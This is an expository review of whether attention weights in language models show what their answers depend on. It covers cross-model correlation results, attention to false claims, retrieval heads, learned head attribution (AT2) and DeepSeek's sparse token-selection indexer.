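If attention weights showed what a model's answer depended on, models with similar attention weights should depend on similar parts of the input. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Surrogate Fidelity* on 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. They removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and measured the change in preference for "yes" over "no" in eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They also recorded attention weights for five open ones.

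The table gives the median $r^2$ over pairs of models, where $r^2$ is the share of variation in one quantity that a linear function of the other explains.

| Quantities compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Mean attention in two open models | 0.904 |
| Attention rollout in two open models | 0.861 |
| Answers of two models | 0.718 |
| Effects of removing a sentence in two models | 0.451 |
| Mean attention in an open model and effects of removal in a second model | 0.002 |

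The models attended to much the same sentences, but their answers often depended on different ones. Even Qwen 2.5-0.5B, whose answers had little in common with those of the larger models, had similar attention. Some of this similarity may come from features unrelated to the question, such as attention to the start of the prompt. The result also held on the other benchmarks, where the attention weights explained at most about 5 percent of the effects.

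The choice of summary also made a large difference. Rollout and mean attention from the same models were almost unrelated, with an $r^2$ of at most 0.054. Two researchers reporting "attention" for the same model could therefore identify different sentences as important.

However, the figure of 0.002 probably overstates how badly attention fails. Attention weights are never negative, but removing a sentence can raise or lower the preference for "yes". Suppose two sentences each have a weight of 0.4, and two others have 0.1 each. Removing one of the first two lowers the preference for "yes" by 3, removing the other raises it by 3, and removing either of the rest has no effect. The two sentences that matter have the highest weights, but the correlation between weights and effects is zero. The formula that Chlenski and colleagues give keeps the sign of the effects, so their test partly measures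 whether attention can distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Serrano and Smith's comparison with gradients had a similar bias.

They also used removals in Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. For the one-third of prompts where a single sentence gave Qwen's answer the strongest support, the prediction was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent by chance and 63 percent from counting shared words. For the other two-thirds, it was right only 47 percent of the time. Models seem to depend on the same sentence more often when a single sentence settles the question.

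### More attention to a false claim

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open models questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always "yes", whether or not X is true, but the models often answered "no" when X was false.

For each false claim, Nguyen and Salim measured the share of the last prompt token's attention that went to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. The share was higher for wrong answers in all ten models, and the difference was statistically significant in nine, even after they controlled for the claim's length. The share was 7.1 percent for wrong answers and 3.8 percent for right ones in Qwen 3.5 35B, and 2.2 and 1.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

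The models seem to answer wrongly because they check the claim instead of answering the question. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to check facts, accuracy on false claims with phrases such as "I believe" and "I think" rose from 48.3 to 80.7 percent. The attention weights therefore gave a faint but fairly consistent sign that a model was using information it should have ignored. This is some evidence for the weights as an explanation, because they should not look right when a model depends on the wrong information.

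To test whether the attention caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim lowered the attention scores from the answer to the claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false claims rose from 59 to 71 percent. Its accuracy at judging whether false claims were true fell only from 83 to 80 percent, so the model had not simply become more inclined to answer "yes". But none of the other nine models clearly benefited, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse.

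Mixing is one possible explanation for the weak effect. The intervention reduced only the answer's direct attention to the claim. The other prompt tokens had already attended to the claim as usual, so the answer could still get the same information from their vectors.

### Heads that retrieve facts

Averaging attention weights over all heads can hide a few heads whose weights are informative. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified heads that copy facts from long texts into the answer. Researchers find these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which they hide a short statement among irrelevant passages and ask the model a question about it. The test is designed so that the output depends on a small, unknown part of the input, since the statement determines the answer and can be anywhere in the text.

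*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gives the exact criterion. A head copies a token if the token it attends to most is the same as the one the model is generating. Its retrieval score is the fraction of the hidden statement that it copies in this way:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{\text{tokens of the statement copied by head } h}{\text{tokens in the statement}}$$

Heads above a chosen threshold count as retrieval heads. They typically make up less than 5 percent of all heads, according to *DySCO* (2026).

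For these heads, attention weights are much closer to what a reader of an attention plot expects, because the token with the highest weight during copying is the one that appears in the output. The criterion alone doesn't establish that the head caused the output, since a head could attend to the right token while other heads produce the output. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* supports a causal role by arguing that some methods for compressing long texts produce false answers because they remove these heads. The vision-language models that Park and colleagues tested likewise became much worse at locating objects without a small set of heads.

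*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that selecting attention heads by whether they copy text word for word can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, and that heads found this way transfer poorly to other kinds of text. The paper instead selects heads by how much weight they put on passages relevant to a question, using examples from realistic tasks.

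### Learning which heads to use

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let data determine how much each head counts. Their method, AT2, assigns a score to each source, which can be a word or sentence in the text that the model received:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(s)$$

Here $a_{lh}(s)$ is the weight that head *h* in layer *l* puts on source *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_{lh}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. The researchers blocked random halves of the sources, measured how the probability of the model's answer changed, and chose the coefficients so that the scores predicted these changes.

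Blocking many sources at once also helps with repetition, which makes leave-one-out tests misleading. If two sentences each suffice for the answer, each is blocked in about half of the trials that test the other, so both get some credit.

Simply averaging attention weights across heads worked fairly well for some models and very badly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini. To see how an average can fail, suppose one of 20 heads puts 30 percent of its weight on the sentence that matters, while the other 19 ignore that sentence and each put 2 percent on an irrelevant one. The irrelevant sentence ranks first because its average is 1.9 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for the sentence that matters.

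In one example, Phi-3.5-mini used a report on an American football game to answer a question about a player's shortest field goal. Average attention gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 gave high scores to the tokens related to the field goals in the answer.

AT2 predicted the effects of removing parts of the input about as accurately as methods that need at least 32 extra runs of the model for every answer, and more accurately than gradients did. After training, which takes about 64,000 runs, AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of one run. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also traced a reasoning model's answers back to its written reasoning.

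HotpotQA is a collection of questions that each require two passages from a larger set. Running the model again with only the passages that had the highest AT2 scores improved its answers, and did so more than choosing passages by average attention.

These results help to explain the near-zero correlation that Chlenski and colleagues found. A transformer's attention weights do contain information about which parts of the input its output depends on, but that information is in particular heads, and averaging across heads can hide it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to measure the effects of removing parts of the input to find out which heads to use. Those measurements therefore justify the explanation, and the attention weights make it possible to extend them to new answers with little computation.

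### Models that read only selected tokens

The best evidence that a single attention step needs only a small part of a long text comes from models that cannot attend to the rest. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an open model that handles up to 128,000 tokens but attends to only 2,048 of them at each step, or about 1.6 percent. A small extra component, the indexer, gives every earlier token *s* a score for the current token *t*:

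$$I_{t,s} = \sum_j w_{t,j} \cdot \text{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the sum runs over the indexer's own small heads. Ordinary attention then uses the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. This takes far less computation than full attention on long texts.

DeepSeek started from an existing model with full attention. It first summed that model's attention weights over all heads, rescaled them to sum to one and trained the indexer to predict them. It then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with the selection in place. The new model performed about as well as its predecessor on short and long texts, and scored four points higher on one independent test of reasoning over long documents.

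For the task, this means each step can do without almost all of a long text, although 2,048 tokens is still several pages. An answer can depend on more than 2,048 tokens because the selection changes from token to token and from layer to layer. Two layers that each select 2,048 positions could reach more than four million, far more than the text contains.

In this model, a token outside the selection contributes nothing directly to that step, which softmax weights can't guarantee. Its information may still arrive through a selected token that has already attended to it. Because the model trained for so long with the restriction, its success doesn't show that its predecessor ignored the same tokens. The sparse version of GPT-2 that Draye and colleagues trained has the same limitation.

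An indexer that learned from total attention could discard most tokens with little loss, so a very low attention weight appears to be a fairly good sign that a token isn't needed at that step. A high weight is less informative, because the tokens the indexer selects can include attention sinks and others that contribute little.

Permanently deleting tokens is riskier than leaving them out of one step. Some systems save memory by deleting tokens that have received little attention so far, but Dangal and Shakya warn that this may remove tokens whose vectors still matter. DeepSeek's indexer makes a new selection for every token, so a token that was useless for a thousand steps can still be selected if a later question concerns it.

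The next version, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), handles a million tokens. It first compresses each group of neighboring tokens into a single entry and then selects among the entries, but it keeps a small window of recent tokens uncompressed. Outside that window, each attention weight applies to a whole group, so the weight does not show which token in the group the model used.
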